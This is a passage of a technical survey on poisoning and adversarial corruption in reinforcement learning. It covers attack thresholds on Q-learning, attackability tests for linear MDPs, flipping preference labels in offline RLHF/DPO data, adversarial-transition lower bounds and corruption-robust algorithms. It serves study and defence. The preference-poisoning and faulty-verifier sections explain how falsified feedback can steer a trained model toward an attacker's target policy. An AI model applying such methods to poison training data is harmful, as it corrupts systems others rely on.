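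The earlier bound for a persistent bias still holds, so the table's long-run error is at most $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$. Zhang and colleagues prove this by showing that the table always stays between those of two imaginary Q-learners, one receiving the true rewards plus $\Delta$ and the other the true rewards minus $\Delta$.

It follows that the learner eventually finds the optimal policy despite the attack if

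$$\Delta<\frac{1-\gamma}{2}\times\text{(smallest gap between the best and second-best action in any state)}.$$

For the pump, this limit is $0.05\times0.363=0.018$. Zhang and colleagues also show that the attacker can impose its target policy if $\Delta$ exceeds $(1+\gamma)/2$ times the largest gap it has to reverse. A $\Delta$ above $0.95\times0.363=0.345$ is therefore enough to make the learner run a worn pump.

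An attack can succeed even below the upper threshold. If the meter shows 0.59 for running a worn pump, −0.19 for servicing it and 0.81 for running a sound one, no reward changes by more than 0.19, yet always running becomes optimal. In the paper's simulations of a five-state chain, the lower threshold was 0.0069 and the upper one 0.132, but attacks with $\Delta=0.1$ also succeeded. However, the learner in those simulations used a constant step size of 0.9, which the theorem's conditions exclude.

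Adaptive attacks worked much faster than fixed ones. The learner's table did not match the target policy for about 30 of 100,000 steps under an adaptive attack with $\Delta=1$, compared with about 9,430 under a fixed attack with $\Delta=0.2$. The difference in $\Delta$ explains part of this gap, but when both kinds of attack had the same limit of 2, the time fixed attacks needed grew roughly exponentially with the length of the chain, while the time adaptive attacks needed grew only linearly.

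Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards so that good and bad actions differ by a wide margin. Multiplying all the rewards by ten would widen every gap tenfold, but this helps only if the attacker can't scale up its changes too.

An attacker may instead have to keep falsified rewards within the range of the true ones. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, prove that when this range is 0 to 1, falsifying rewards is not always enough to make the learner adopt the chosen policy. They assume that the attacker leaves the feedback on target actions alone, since falsifying it would require tampering in almost every episode.

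One example has two states and episodes of two steps. The target action, "stay", gives a reward of 0.25 in state 1 and 0.6 in state 2. The other action, "switch", moves the learner to the other state and gives a reward of 1. Starting in state 1, staying twice earns 0.5. Even if the attacker changes the reward shown for switching to 0, a learner that switches once and then stays in state 2 sees a total reward of 0.6. The target policy can't become optimal because the unaltered reward for staying in state 2 is too high.

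The pump is another such case. Servicing already gives a reading of 0, so an attacker limited to readings between 0 and 1 cannot make the learner prefer running a worn pump by lowering the reward for servicing. The attacker has to falsify the rewards for running instead, as the rigged meter did, and keep doing so for as long as the pump runs.

Rangi and colleagues also show that replacing the learner's actions alone is not always enough. An attacker that can both replace actions and falsify their rewards can impose any target policy on any learner whose regret is of order $\sqrt T$ over $T$ episodes, without knowing the MDP. The total corruption required is of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors. This order is the best possible, because some algorithms designed for a limited corruption budget withstand anything smaller. If rewards are unbounded, falsifying rewards alone is enough,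 again with total corruption of order $\sqrt T$.

### Environments that resist ordinary attacks

Two-state examples show that an attacker cannot induce some target policies, but a user needs to know whether this is true of a particular environment. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives a test for *linear MDPs*, in which the mean reward and the next-state probabilities are linear functions of $d$ known features of each state-action pair. MDPs with a separate table entry for every pair are a special case.

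The test looks for false reward parameters that make the target policy look best by as large a gap as possible. They have to satisfy three conditions:

1. In every state that the target policy visits, its action is better than any other action by at least $\epsilon$.
2. The rewards for the target policy's own actions in those states stay as they are.
3. The parameters stay within the size limit for linear MDPs.

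An MDP is attackable if, for any no-regret learner, some attack makes the learner follow the target policy in all but a vanishing share of $T$ episodes, at a total cost that grows more slowly than $T$. By the theorem, this is possible if and only if $\epsilon^*>0$, where $\epsilon^*$ is the largest achievable $\epsilon$. When $\epsilon^*>0$, the attack works because low regret limits how often the learner can depart from the target policy. In the two-state example of Rangi and colleagues, $\epsilon^*$ is $0.5-0.6=-0.1$, so the MDP is not attackable.

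Some environments resist this attack because a learner can infer the value of one action from unaltered data about another. Suppose there is one state and one feature, which equals 0.5 for action A and 1 for action B. The reward is the feature times an unknown number $\theta=0.6$, so A gives 0.3 and B gives 0.6. The attacker wants the learner to choose A. If the attacker leaves A's reward at 0.3, $\theta$ must be 0.6 and B's reward must also be 0.6. A's reward is then 0.3 lower than B's, so $\epsilon^*$ is −0.3.

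The standard algorithm for linear MDPs, LSVI-UCB, fits $\theta$ to all the data by least squares and adds an optimistic bonus. It ranks A first only if its estimate of $\theta$ is negative. The estimate has the same sign as the sum of feature times reward over all records, and each unaltered record of A adds $0.5\times0.3=0.15$ to this sum. After 990,000 plays of A, the attacker must have changed the rewards by at least 148,500 in total to keep the sum negative. The total change required therefore grows in proportion to the number of rounds, even though LSVI-UCB has no special defence.

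A learner that keeps separate averages for A and B is much easier to fool. If the attacker shows a reward of 0 whenever the learner plays B, A looks better by 0.3. This learner also has low regret on clean data, so resistance depends on using the shared feature. This is consistent with the theorem, because attackability requires a successful attack on every no-regret learner, and the argument for the "only if" half gives only one learner that resists, LSVI-UCB. A user can't rely on $\epsilon^*\le0$ without checking which learner they have.

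The rating also applies to one target policy at a time, so an environment may resist one policy but not another that is equally harmful. "Resists" means only that the attack has a high cost. The rigged meter defeats the pump's learner at a cost of 0.5 per step, which an attacker with permanent control of the meter may sustain.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues bound the cost of a two-stage attack at order $T^{3/4}$ for an attacker that doesn't know the MDP, provided that a long list of conditions holds. They note that if this attack fails, a different construction might still succeed, so the failure proves little about safety.

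### Neural networks and preference data

Theorems about tables and known features don't cover many of the learners in use. Watkins and Dayan's convergence theorem requires a separate value for each state-action pair, but a neural network shares its parameters among all of them. Q-learning with a neural network can diverge even in a fixed environment with clean data, and many other deep learners also lack a convergence guarantee. There is therefore no guarantee for an attack on such a learner to remove, and the attacker can't be sure that the learner will find the policy that the altered feedback favours.

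Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues trained neural networks to find features that make three simulated control tasks approximately linear, then tested their rating on those tasks. The target policies were to run backwards (Half-Cheetah), climb the wrong hill (MountainCar) and hold a pendulum at 90 degrees instead of upright. They collected 100 learned representations for each rating, vulnerable or robust, and attacked learners for up to 20,000 episodes. They judged success by whether the growth of the attacker's total cost slowed, and separately by whether the learner adopted the target behaviour.

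| Task | Rated vulnerable: attack succeeded, by cost | Rated vulnerable: attack succeeded, by behaviour | Rated robust: attack failed, by cost | Rated robust: attack failed, by behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

The rating predicted most outcomes, but it erred more often in the cases that matter most to a defender. In MountainCar, the attack produced the target behaviour in 12% of the cases rated robust. Different training runs on the same task also produced representations with different ratings, so the rating describes a learned representation, not the task. The paper acknowledges that there may be no guarantee for the original environment, although its conclusion claims accurate predictions there. A run of 20,000 episodes also can't show how the cost grows in the long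 term.

Language models often learn from human preferences instead of numerical rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between pairs of answers, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fits the model to a fixed set of these choices without first learning a reward function. The learner collects no new data, so there are no departures from the chosen policy to count. The attacker changes the data set once, before training.

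*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* analyses an attacker who reverses some of the recorded choices. The model is much simpler than a language model. It is log-linear, meaning that each answer has fixed features, training sets only the weights on those features, and an answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of the weighted sum of its features.

With a regularisation term that penalises large changes to the weights, the DPO loss has a single minimum, where its gradient is zero. Reversing one preference in the data shifts the gradient by a vector that doesn't depend on the current weights and has length at most $2\beta$, where $\beta$ is a parameter of DPO. To make training end at the target weights, the attacker has to cancel the gradient that the clean data produce there. If that gradient has length $G$, this takes at least $G/(2\beta)$ reversals. With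 $\beta=0.1$ and $G=3$, for example, the attacker needs at least 15 reversals to reach the target exactly.

The paper also gives stronger impossibility results, which use the directions of the shifts and hold for every method of choosing the reversals. When the shifts point in very different directions, their sum grows slowly, so even the best choice of $K$ reversals may be too weak. But if enough suitable records exist, the convergence guarantee helps the attacker, as a regret bound does online. Once the remaining gradient at the target weights is small, ordinary training is guaranteed to end close to those weights.

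The experiments used the Stanford Human Preferences data set. In one test with 50 comparisons, the researchers chose seven to reverse, computed the resulting target and checked whether two algorithms could recover the seven. Both did so exactly. The absolute differences in probability between the retrained policy and the clean one summed to about 0.224, while recovered attacks on this data set typically came within about 0.012 of their target policies. Each target came from a known set of reversals, so a successful attack always existed, and the tests don't show how often an attacker could reach a target of its own choosing. The attack in the 50-comparison test also required falsifying 14% of the data. For neural networks, the effect of a reversal generally depends on the current weights, so the impossibility results don't carry over directly.

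None of these experiments covers language models that learn from an automatic verifier, such as a program that checks whether an answer is correct. A verifier that wrongly accepts one kind of answer resembles the rigged meter, because it falsifies the reward for the behaviour it encourages. The false rewards become more frequent as training proceeds, so a random audit would be more likely to find them late in training than at the start.

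## When the adversary changes the environment in every episode

The attacks that steer a learner towards a chosen policy mostly give it data from one fixed but wrong MDP. An adversary can also pick a new reward or transition function for every episode, so that no single MDP generates the data. The learner is then usually compared with the best fixed policy in hindsight. If only the rewards change, the learner can still keep its regret to order $\sqrt K$ over $K$ episodes, however the adversary picks them. If the transitions change too, performing nearly as well as the best fixed policy can take an impractical amount of computation or number of episodes.

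### Why learners can cope with changing rewards

Let $q_h^{\pi,P}(s,a)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ at step $h$ and takes action $a$ there, when the transition function is $P$. These probabilities make up the policy's occupancy measure. If the rewards in an episode are $r$, the expected return is

$$V^{\pi}=\sum_{h,s,a}q_h^{\pi,P}(s,a)\,r_h(s,a).$$

Suppose each episode has two steps and starts with a sound pump, and the policy is to always run the pump. At step 2 the pump is still sound with probability 0.8 and worn with probability 0.2, so the expected return is $1+0.8\times1+0.2\times0.4=1.88$. If an adversary changes the step 2 rewards to 0.3 for a sound pump and 0.9 for a worn one, the probabilities stay the same but the expected return falls to $1+0.8\times0.3+0.2\times0.9=1.42$.

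With fixed transitions, a policy's total return over $K$ episodes is its occupancy measure multiplied by the sum of all the reward functions. The best fixed policy in hindsight is the optimal policy for the average reward function. In each episode, the learner picks an occupancy measure $q$, the adversary picks a reward vector $r_k$, and the learner earns their product. This is online linear optimisation, which has well-known solutions that don't require the reward vectors to come from any probability distribution.

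The learner can't pick just any $q$. The probability of arriving in a state must equal the probability of acting there:

$$\sum_a q_{h+1}(s',a)=\sum_{s,a}q_h(s,a)\,P(s'\mid s,a).$$

Together with the starting state, these equations define a convex set that stays the same as long as $P$ does. A common algorithm, online mirror descent, moves $q$ after each episode towards values that would have earned more, with a penalty for moving far. It then recovers a policy by dividing $q_h(s,a)$ by its sum over all actions in $s$. With step size $\eta$, the regret is at most about $D/\eta+\eta GK$, where $D$ depends on the distance from the initial $q$ to the best one, and $G$ on the size of the reward vectors. Choosing $\eta=\sqrt{D/(GK)}$ gives a bound of $2\sqrt{DGK}$, which is where the $\sqrt K$ comes from.

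Under bandit feedback the learner sees only part of each reward vector, so it has to estimate the rest. Algorithms usually do this with losses instead of rewards, dividing each observed loss by the probability of observing it. For example, if the learner visits a state-action pair with probability 0.2 and the loss there is 0.6, it records 3 in episodes with a visit and 0 in episodes without one, which averages to 0.6. If the learner doesn't know $P$, it can't calculate the visit probability exactly, so it uses an upper bound based on transitions from all past episodes, which it can pool because $P$ is fixed.

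Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour (2009) began this line of research. In *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues (2013) report an algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt T$ over $T$ steps if the learner knows the transitions and the starting state's influence fades quickly. Zimin and Neu (2013) optimised over occupancy measures, and Chi Jin, Tiancheng Jin and colleagues (2020) handled unknown transitions and bandit feedback together. For that case, Schlisselberg and colleagues prove a regret of about $H^2S\sqrt{AK}$ for large $K$, up to logarithmic factors.

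More recent papers refine these bounds but keep the transitions fixed. *Improved Regret via Variance-Aware Policy Optimization in Adversarial MDPs* (2026), for example, allows a new reward function in every episode but only one $P$, which the learner may or may not know. *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) gives bounds that are tighter when the sequence of losses is easier. It also proves that not knowing the transitions can force regret of order $\sqrt{H^2SAK}$ even if the losses never change and the learner sees all of them after every episode.

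### What one changed transition does

The adversary now leaves the pump's rewards unchanged but sets the chance of wear at step 1 separately for each episode. The operator still runs the pump every time.

| Episode | Chance of wear | Probability of running a sound pump at step 2 | Probability of running a worn pump at step 2 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.88 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.40 |
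| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.00 |

The same policy has three occupancy measures, so there is no single $q$ to multiply by the sum of the rewards. The constraints on occupancy measures depend on $P$, so the set the algorithm searches also changes from episode to episode. Schlisselberg and colleagues point out that policy-optimisation methods, which adjust the policy directly, have the same problem. The proofs for these methods also need the benchmark policy to have a fixed occupancy measure.

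Replacing the changing transitions with their average doesn't solve this. Suppose there are two rooms, A and B, and each episode has two moves. In odd episodes both moves leave the learner where it is, and in even episodes both moves take it to the other room. A learner that starts in A therefore always ends in A. But under the average transition function, each move changes the room with probability ½, so the learner would end in A only half the time. Averaging each move separately loses the fact that both moves in an episode follow the same rule.

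### Full information: enough data but too much computation

With full information about losses and transitions, the learner can calculate how well any policy would have done, including policies it has never tried, so it doesn't need to explore. One solution is Hedge, which treats every policy as an expert and follows each with a probability that falls exponentially with its past losses.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues use a variant of it for a single unbroken run of $T$ steps, in which the adversary fixes all transitions and losses in advance. An unbroken run creates a difficulty, because a learner that switches to a new policy starts from a different state than if it had followed that policy all along. Their algorithm therefore switches rarely. The theorem also assumes that under every deterministic policy and every allowed transition function, the difference between any two distributions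 over states shrinks by at least a factor $e^{-1/\tau}$ per step. For losses between 0 and 1 and a set $\Pi$ of policies to compete with, the expected regret is at most

$$(4+2\tau^2)\sqrt{T\log|\Pi|}+\log|\Pi|.$$

With 100 states, two actions, $\tau=1$ and a million steps, the bound for all deterministic policies is about 50,000, or 0.05 per step. The algorithm needs only a modest amount of data because the bound depends on the number of policies only through its logarithm. But it has to maintain a weight for each of the $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) policies.

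An episodic problem has $A^{HS}$ deterministic Markov policies, since the learner picks one of $A$ actions for each step and state. Hedge then has regret of order $H\sqrt{K\log A^{HS}}=\sqrt{H^3SK\log A}$, and Schlisselberg and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this order.

The requirement to see the transitions is demanding. In the reviews NeurIPS published with the 2013 paper, one reviewer objected that revealing the transitions removes most of the learning from the problem. The researchers acknowledged that the assumption can be strong, but replied that estimating the policies' expected losses without it seemed very challenging.

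Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also give evidence that no efficient algorithm exists, even with full information. They use the problem of learning noisy parities. In each round, the learner sees a string of $n$ bits and predicts a label, 0 or 1. A parity rule predicts 1 if the number of ones in a fixed subset of the positions is odd, and 0 otherwise. The labels may be arbitrary, and the learner has to do nearly as well as the best parity rule. Nobody has proved that this is hard, but the best known algorithm they cite takes time $2^{O(n/\log n)}$, and some cryptographic schemes rely on the difficulty of this and related problems.

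The reduction turns each string into a graph with two parallel tracks, a and b. The learner starts on track a and passes the bits in order. At a 1, the learner can stay on its track or cross to the other, but at a 0 it has to stay. Its loss is 1 if it finishes on track a when the label is 1 or on track b when the label is 0, and 0 otherwise, so finishing on track b amounts to predicting 1.

For the parity rule that uses bits 1 and 3, the matching policy crosses at those bits whenever it can. On the string 101, it crosses to b at the first bit, stays there at the second and crosses back to a at the third, so it predicts 0. On 110, it crosses only at the first bit and predicts 1. Every parity rule has a policy like this with the same losses. An efficient algorithm with low regret against fixed policies would therefore also learn noisy parities efficiently.

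The argument works even though the learner sees each graph before choosing its path, but it requires the adversary to control both the graphs and the losses. Efficient algorithms exist if the graphs come from a fixed distribution and only the losses are adversarial, or if an adversary chooses the graphs but the losses come from a fixed distribution. In the second case, the regret for graphs with $n$ nodes is of order $n^3\sqrt T$ over $T$ episodes, even against the best path in each episode.

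Another efficient algorithm works when the adversary uses few different graphs. With $N$ graphs of $L$ layers each, its regret is of order $LN\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors, so it is useful if $N$ is much smaller than $\sqrt T$. The parity argument requires a number of graphs proportional to $T$. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues left open the cases in between.

### Bandit feedback: the combination lock

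Tian and colleagues prove that under bandit feedback, some problems require a very large number of episodes, even for a learner with unlimited computing power. Their proof uses a combination lock with a fixed code and randomly changing transitions. Schlisselberg and colleagues give a simpler version with two states, which works as follows for a two-digit code.

The learner presses 0 or 1, enters a red or a blue room, and presses 0 or 1 again. The lock opens only if both presses match the code, which is 1 and then 0 in this example. Before each episode, the adversary flips a coin. If it lands heads, the correct first press leads to the red room and the wrong one to the blue room. If it lands tails, the rooms are swapped.

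| Presses | Room if heads | Room if tails | Does the lock open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | Red | Blue | Yes |
| 1, 1 | Red | Blue | No |
| 0, 0 | Blue | Red | No |
| 0, 1 | Blue | Red | No |

Whatever the learner presses first, it enters the red room in half of the episodes. The same would be true if the first digit of the code were 0. The learner doesn't see the coin, so the colour of the room gives it no information about the code. It learns about the code only from whether the lock opens, and a failed attempt doesn't show which press was wrong.

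A longer lock uses a separate coin for every step. A correct press in the on-track room leads to the next on-track room, while a wrong press leads off track for the rest of the episode. Every sequence of colours is equally likely whatever the learner presses, so a lock with $H$ digits is as hard as a bandit problem with $2^H$ arms. The learner's pooled transition estimates also converge to a model in which each press leads to either room half the time, so planning with that model can't reveal the code.

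If the coins always landed the same way, the lock would be an ordinary MDP. With 20 digits there are 78 combinations of step, room and press, and a learner that tried each one could plan a route to the reward. With fresh coins in each episode, the learner has to search through $2^{20}$ codes, or about a million.

If opening the lock always gave a reward of 1 and failing gave 0, a learner would need to find the code only once, and its regret would then stop growing. The stronger bound uses random rewards. The right code gives a reward of 1 with probability $½+\varepsilon$, and every other code with probability ½. A learner needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ attempts with a code to notice the difference, but with $M$ codes and $K$ episodes it can make only $K/M$ attempts with each. If the adversary sets $\varepsilon$ near $\sqrt{M/K}$, the learner can't reliably find the right code and loses about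 $\varepsilon$ per episode. The total is $\varepsilon K=\sqrt{MK}$. With $M=2^H$, this gives the bound of Tian and colleagues, which says that in the worst case regret is at least of order

$$\min\left(\sqrt{2^HK},\,K\right).$$

For $H=20$, regret can therefore grow linearly for roughly the first million episodes. After 100 million episodes, the bound is about 10 million, or 0.1 per episode, up to a constant factor. For $H=40$, linear growth can last for roughly a trillion episodes.

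This adversary doesn't react to the learner and could fix the code and flip all the coins before the first episode. The benchmark is simple, because pressing the digits of the code and ignoring the rooms is optimal in every episode. Remembering earlier rooms doesn't help the learner, and the lower bound also covers learners with memory.

Full information would make the lock easy. The two presses lead to different rooms from a room on track and to the same room from a room off track. A learner that saw one episode's complete transition function could therefore read off every digit except the last, which affects only the reward.

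Schlisselberg and colleagues compare all four combinations of feedback when the adversary chooses both transitions and losses. The table gives their bounds on regret against the best Markov policy, omitting constants and logarithms of $K$.

| Losses the learner sees | Transitions the learner sees | Order of the regret |
|---|---|---|
| All | All | $\sqrt{H^3SK\log A}$ |
| Only its own | All | Between $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$ and $\sqrt{H^3S^2AK\log A}$ |
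| All | Only its own | At least $\sqrt{A^{H-1}SK}$ |
| Only its own | Only its own | $\sqrt{A^HSK}$, apart from factors polynomial in $H$ |

The exponential term appears only if the learner doesn't see the full transitions. Seeing every loss saves at most about one factor of $A$ under the square root. Logging how the environment would have responded to other actions therefore helps far more than logging only their rewards. The algorithms behind the upper bounds all keep a weight for every deterministic policy, so they remain impractical for large problems.

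When the episode length $H$ is fixed, the average regret tends to zero even with adversarial transitions, because $\sqrt{A^HSK}$ grows more slowly than $K$. Jin and colleagues describe no-regret learning in this setting as impossible, which is too strong for fixed $H$. The lower bound excludes an algorithm whose required number of episodes is always polynomial in $H$.

The adversary can cause this difficulty without using many environments. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) models the adversary as an opponent in a game with fixed rules. In one of the paper's constructions, the opponent picks one of only $H$ Markov policies at random in each episode, and the learner sees the opponent's actions but not which policy it picked. Regret is still at least of order $\min(K,2^H)/H$, so an environment that switches at random between 20 hidden modes could be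 as difficult as a malicious opponent.

If the opponent reveals its policy after each episode, Liu and colleagues' algorithm achieves regret of order $\sqrt{H^4S^2AK}$ against the best Markov policy. They also prove the computation remains hard in general, even if the learner knows the game and the opponent chooses at random from a small known set of Markov policies.

### When the best policy needs a memory

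In a fixed MDP, an optimal policy can choose each action using only the current state and step. When the transition function differs between episodes, earlier transitions in an episode can reveal which function applies.

Suppose that in each episode an agent walks through a green or a yellow room into a hall with two doors. In green episodes only the left door gives a reward of 1, and in yellow episodes only the right door does. The adversary makes 60% of the episodes green. In the hall, a Markov policy can't tell which room the agent came through, so the best one always takes the left door and earns an average of 0.6 per episode. A policy that remembers the colour earns 1. Over 10,000 episodes, a learner with zero regret against the best Markov policy therefore earns 4,000 less than the policy that remembers the colour.

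*Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) shows that optimal policies must depend on history when an adversary chooses the transitions. It gives an algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt{(SA)^HK}$ over $K$ episodes and a matching lower bound. With $S=2$ states, $A=2$ actions and $H=20$ steps, $(SA)^H$ is about a trillion, while the factor for the Markov benchmark, $A^HS$, is about two million. Guaranteeing the same average regret against the stronger, history-dependent benchmark therefore takes about half a million times as many episodes, up to factors polynomial in $H$.

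Even revealing the opponent's policy after every episode doesn't remove this cost. Liu and colleagues prove a lower bound of order $\min(K,2^H)$ for the history-dependent benchmark in that setting, although the Markov benchmark needs only polynomially many episodes. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with $H$, and each may call for a different action. If the opponent uses only $N$ different policies, their algorithm competes with history-dependent policies at a regret of order

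$$\sqrt{H^4S^2AK}+\sqrt{NSAH^3K}+\sqrt{N^2H^2K}.$$

### When only a few steps are vulnerable

The exponential factor is smaller in the model of Schlisselberg and colleagues, where the adversary controls the transitions at only $\Lambda$ fixed steps of each episode. The other transitions are unknown but fixed, though the adversary can still change the losses everywhere. The transitions are all fixed when $\Lambda=0$ and all adversarial when $\Lambda=H-1$.

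Their method separates what the adversary can change from what it can't. A *condition* $c$ records what happened at the vulnerable steps so far, as a state, an action and a next state for each. The conditioned occupancy measure $\mu_h(s,a,c)$ is the probability that the policy follows a path through $c$ and then takes action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$, calculated as if the transitions listed in $c$ were certain. The adversary determines only the probability $\varrho_k(c)$ of those transitions in episode $k$. The ordinary occupancy measure combines the two:

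$$q_h^k(s,a)=\sum_c\mu_h(s,a,c)\,\varrho_k(c).$$

For example, suppose each pump episode lasts three steps and the operator always runs the pump. The adversary sets the chance of wear at step 1 to $w_k$ in episode $k$, while the chance at step 2 is always 0.2.

| Outcome of the vulnerable step | Its probability $\varrho_k$ | $\mu$ for a sound pump at step 3 | $\mu$ for a worn pump at step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
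| The pump stays sound | $1-w_k$ | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| The pump wears out | $w_k$ | 0 | 1 |

The probability of a sound pump at step 3 is $0.8(1-w_k)$, which the adversary can set anywhere between 0 and 0.8. But the four values of $\mu$ stay the same in every episode. The learner can therefore use online linear optimisation again, this time over conditioned occupancy measures, where the effective loss is the loss multiplied by $\varrho_k(c)$.

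The learner doesn't have to know $w_k$ for this. Suppose $w_k=0.5$. The pump stays sound at both steps with probability $0.5\times0.8=0.4$. When it does, the learner records the loss it observes at step 3 divided by 0.8. Otherwise it records 0. The average recorded value is half the loss, which is exactly $\varrho_k$ times the loss. In practice the learner has to estimate the 0.8, but it can use data from all episodes because the adversary never changes that transition.

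The resulting policies remember the outcomes of the vulnerable steps. Schlisselberg and colleagues prove that for every history-dependent policy, some policy of this kind achieves the same value, so their algorithm can compete with the stronger benchmark. For large $K$, its regret is of order

$$HS^{\Lambda}\sqrt{SA^{\Lambda+1}K}+H^2S\sqrt{AK},$$

up to logarithmic factors. The exponent contains $\Lambda$ instead of $H$. Some exponential dependence on $\Lambda$ is unavoidable, because an adversary can build a combination lock out of the vulnerable steps alone. The factor $S^\Lambda$ arises because the values of $\mu$ no longer add up to 1. In the pump example they add up to 2 at step 3, and each further vulnerable step can multiply the total by the number of states.

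The bound is useful only if very few steps are vulnerable. Each additional vulnerable step multiplies the bound's first term by $S\sqrt A$, which is 200 for a problem with 100 states and four actions. If the vulnerable steps are consecutive and the benchmark contains only Markov policies, another algorithm reduces this factor to $\sqrt A$, or 2 in the same problem. It chooses one plan for the whole vulnerable stretch, and each episode gives it information about other plans that would have led to the same actions. However, Schlisselberg and colleagues don't have a computationally efficient version of this algorithm.

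The guarantee also depends on the number of vulnerable steps, not the number of vulnerable states. A compromised router that every message passes at the third step makes only that step vulnerable. But a faulty bearing that can wear out whenever the pump runs may make every step vulnerable, and the guarantee is then no better than for a fully adversarial environment.

Both algorithms require the user to specify which steps the adversary controls. If the user knows only the number of these steps, Schlisselberg and colleagues suggest running a separate copy of the algorithm for each possible set of steps and using another algorithm, EXP3, to learn which copy to follow. In a 20-step episode, this requires 190 copies if the adversary controls two steps and 15,504 if it controls five.

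Only the copy that controls an episode gets usable feedback from it, so the others could go without data for a long time. To prevent this, the learner picks a copy at random with probability $\xi$ in each episode. These random choices add about $\xi K$ to the regret, and the errors caused by scarce feedback add about $\sqrt{K/\xi}$. Setting $\xi=K^{-1/3}$ makes both terms $K^{2/3}$. Over a million episodes, $K^{2/3}$ is 10,000, which is 10 times $\sqrt K$, and over a billion episodes it is about 32 times $\sqrt K$. Schlisselberg and colleagues believe that an algorithm that directly accounts for which steps are vulnerable could avoid this extra regret, because the $K^{2/3}$ comes from their generic way of combining the copies.

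## When the total amount of corruption is limited

An adversary that controls the transitions in every episode can make learning take exponentially long, but many adversaries can corrupt only part of the data. A fraudster may get some false records past a filter, or a fault may affect a few hundred episodes out of a million. If the total corruption over $T$ episodes is at most $C$, a learner can keep its regret in the base MDP to order $\sqrt T+C$. The guarantee weakens gradually as $C$ grows, and the average regret per episode still tends to zero if $C$ grows more slowly than $T$.

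### Wider intervals when C is known

A learner that knows the number of false samples, $C$, can widen its confidence intervals to keep false data from making it abandon the best action. If all samples lie between 0 and 1, $C$ false ones change an average of $n$ samples by at most $C/n$, so an interval widened by $C/n$ on each side still contains the true mean with the stated probability.

In the earlier example of active arm elimination, 89 false readings of each arm made the learner discard the better one and lose about 200,000 over a million rounds. Suppose the learner knows that up to 89 readings of each arm may be false, and adds $89/n$ to the width of each arm's interval after $n$ plays of that arm. The intervals then still overlap after the attack, so the learner keeps playing both arms and the uncorrupted readings come to outweigh the false ones. It discards the worse arm after about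 4,600 plays of each, having lost about 920, compared with about 440 without the attack or the widening.

Lykouris and colleagues apply the same idea to UCBVI. They count corrupted episodes, and one such episode can supply up to $H$ false samples for the same state-action pair. Each false sample can distort a future value of up to $H$, so the bonus for a pair with $n$ visits becomes

$$\min\left\{H,\ 2H\sqrt{\frac{2\iota}{n}}+\frac{\bar C H^2}{n}\right\},$$

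where $\iota$ is a logarithmic term and $\bar C$ is the learner's upper limit on $C$.

The extra term is large at first but shrinks faster than the sampling error. Over $N$ visits to one pair, the two kinds of width add up to about

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{C}{n}\approx C\ln N\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\approx2\sqrt N.$$

Summing over all $SA$ state-action pairs gives a regret of order $\sqrt{SAT}+S^2A+SA\bar C$, ignoring logarithms and powers of $H$. Corruption therefore adds the term $SA\bar C$ to the regret instead of multiplying it.

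A user who doesn't know $C$ can guess a limit, $\bar C$. Setting $\bar C=\sqrt{T/(SA)}$ makes the corruption term as large as the ordinary $\sqrt{SAT}$ term, so the worst-case bound grows only by a constant factor. With four state-action pairs and $T=1{,}000{,}000$, this covers up to 500 corrupted episodes. If the true number is larger, the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply. A much higher limit would be safer, but the regret bound would then be high even without corruption.

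The guess also weakens the guarantee on easy problems, where the best actions are clearly better than the others. Ordinary regret on these problems can grow as slowly as $\ln T$, but the bound loses this advantage if it contains a term of order $\sqrt T$. To keep the advantage, the learner would have to set $\bar C$ to about $\ln T$, which is roughly 14 when $T$ is one million.

### Several learners with different tolerances

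To adapt to an unknown $C$, Lykouris and colleagues run about $\log_2T$ versions of UCBVI side by side. Version $\ell$ is meant to tolerate about $2^\ell$ corrupted episodes, and it adds each episode to its own data set with probability at most about $2^{-\ell}$. With a million episodes, there are 20 versions. If 1,000 episodes are corrupted, version 10 is likely to have only about one of them in its data, so widening its confidence intervals by a small, logarithmic amount is enough to protect it. The less tolerant versions learn faster because they keep more data, but corruption can make their estimates wrong.

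The more tolerant versions limit which actions the faster ones can choose. Before each episode, the most tolerant version computes an upper and a lower limit for the value of every action. It rules out any action whose upper limit is below another action's lower limit, and passes the remaining actions to the next most tolerant version, which does the same. Corruption can still cause a fast version to choose badly, but only among the actions it receives.

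Each version picks the most promising of its remaining actions. Active arm elimination gives all remaining actions equal chances, and Lykouris and colleagues prove that this fails badly in an MDP even without an adversary. Their example is a combination lock with fixed transitions. At each of $H$ steps, one action leads towards the reward and all others lead to a dead end. Until the learner has entered the whole code once, every reward is 0 and it cannot rule out any action. Random choices succeed with probability $A^{-H}$ in each episode, so for any number of episodes $K$ up to $A^H/4$, the expected regret is at least $K/8$. With two actions and 20 steps, the expected regret is at least 32,768 over the first 262,144 episodes. An optimistic learner would find the code quickly because it seeks out steps it hasn't yet explored.

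MDPs create two further problems for supervision. First, a tolerant version can supervise a fast one only in states it has data about, and its own policy might never visit the states a misled version reaches. The algorithm therefore sometimes switches to a more tolerant version in the middle of an episode, which then gathers data in the states the fast version has led to. Second, UCBVI stops taking an action that looks bad without ever proving that it is bad. Each version therefore also computes limits from all past episodes, widened to allow for $2^\ell$ corrupted episodes, and uses whichever limits are tighter.

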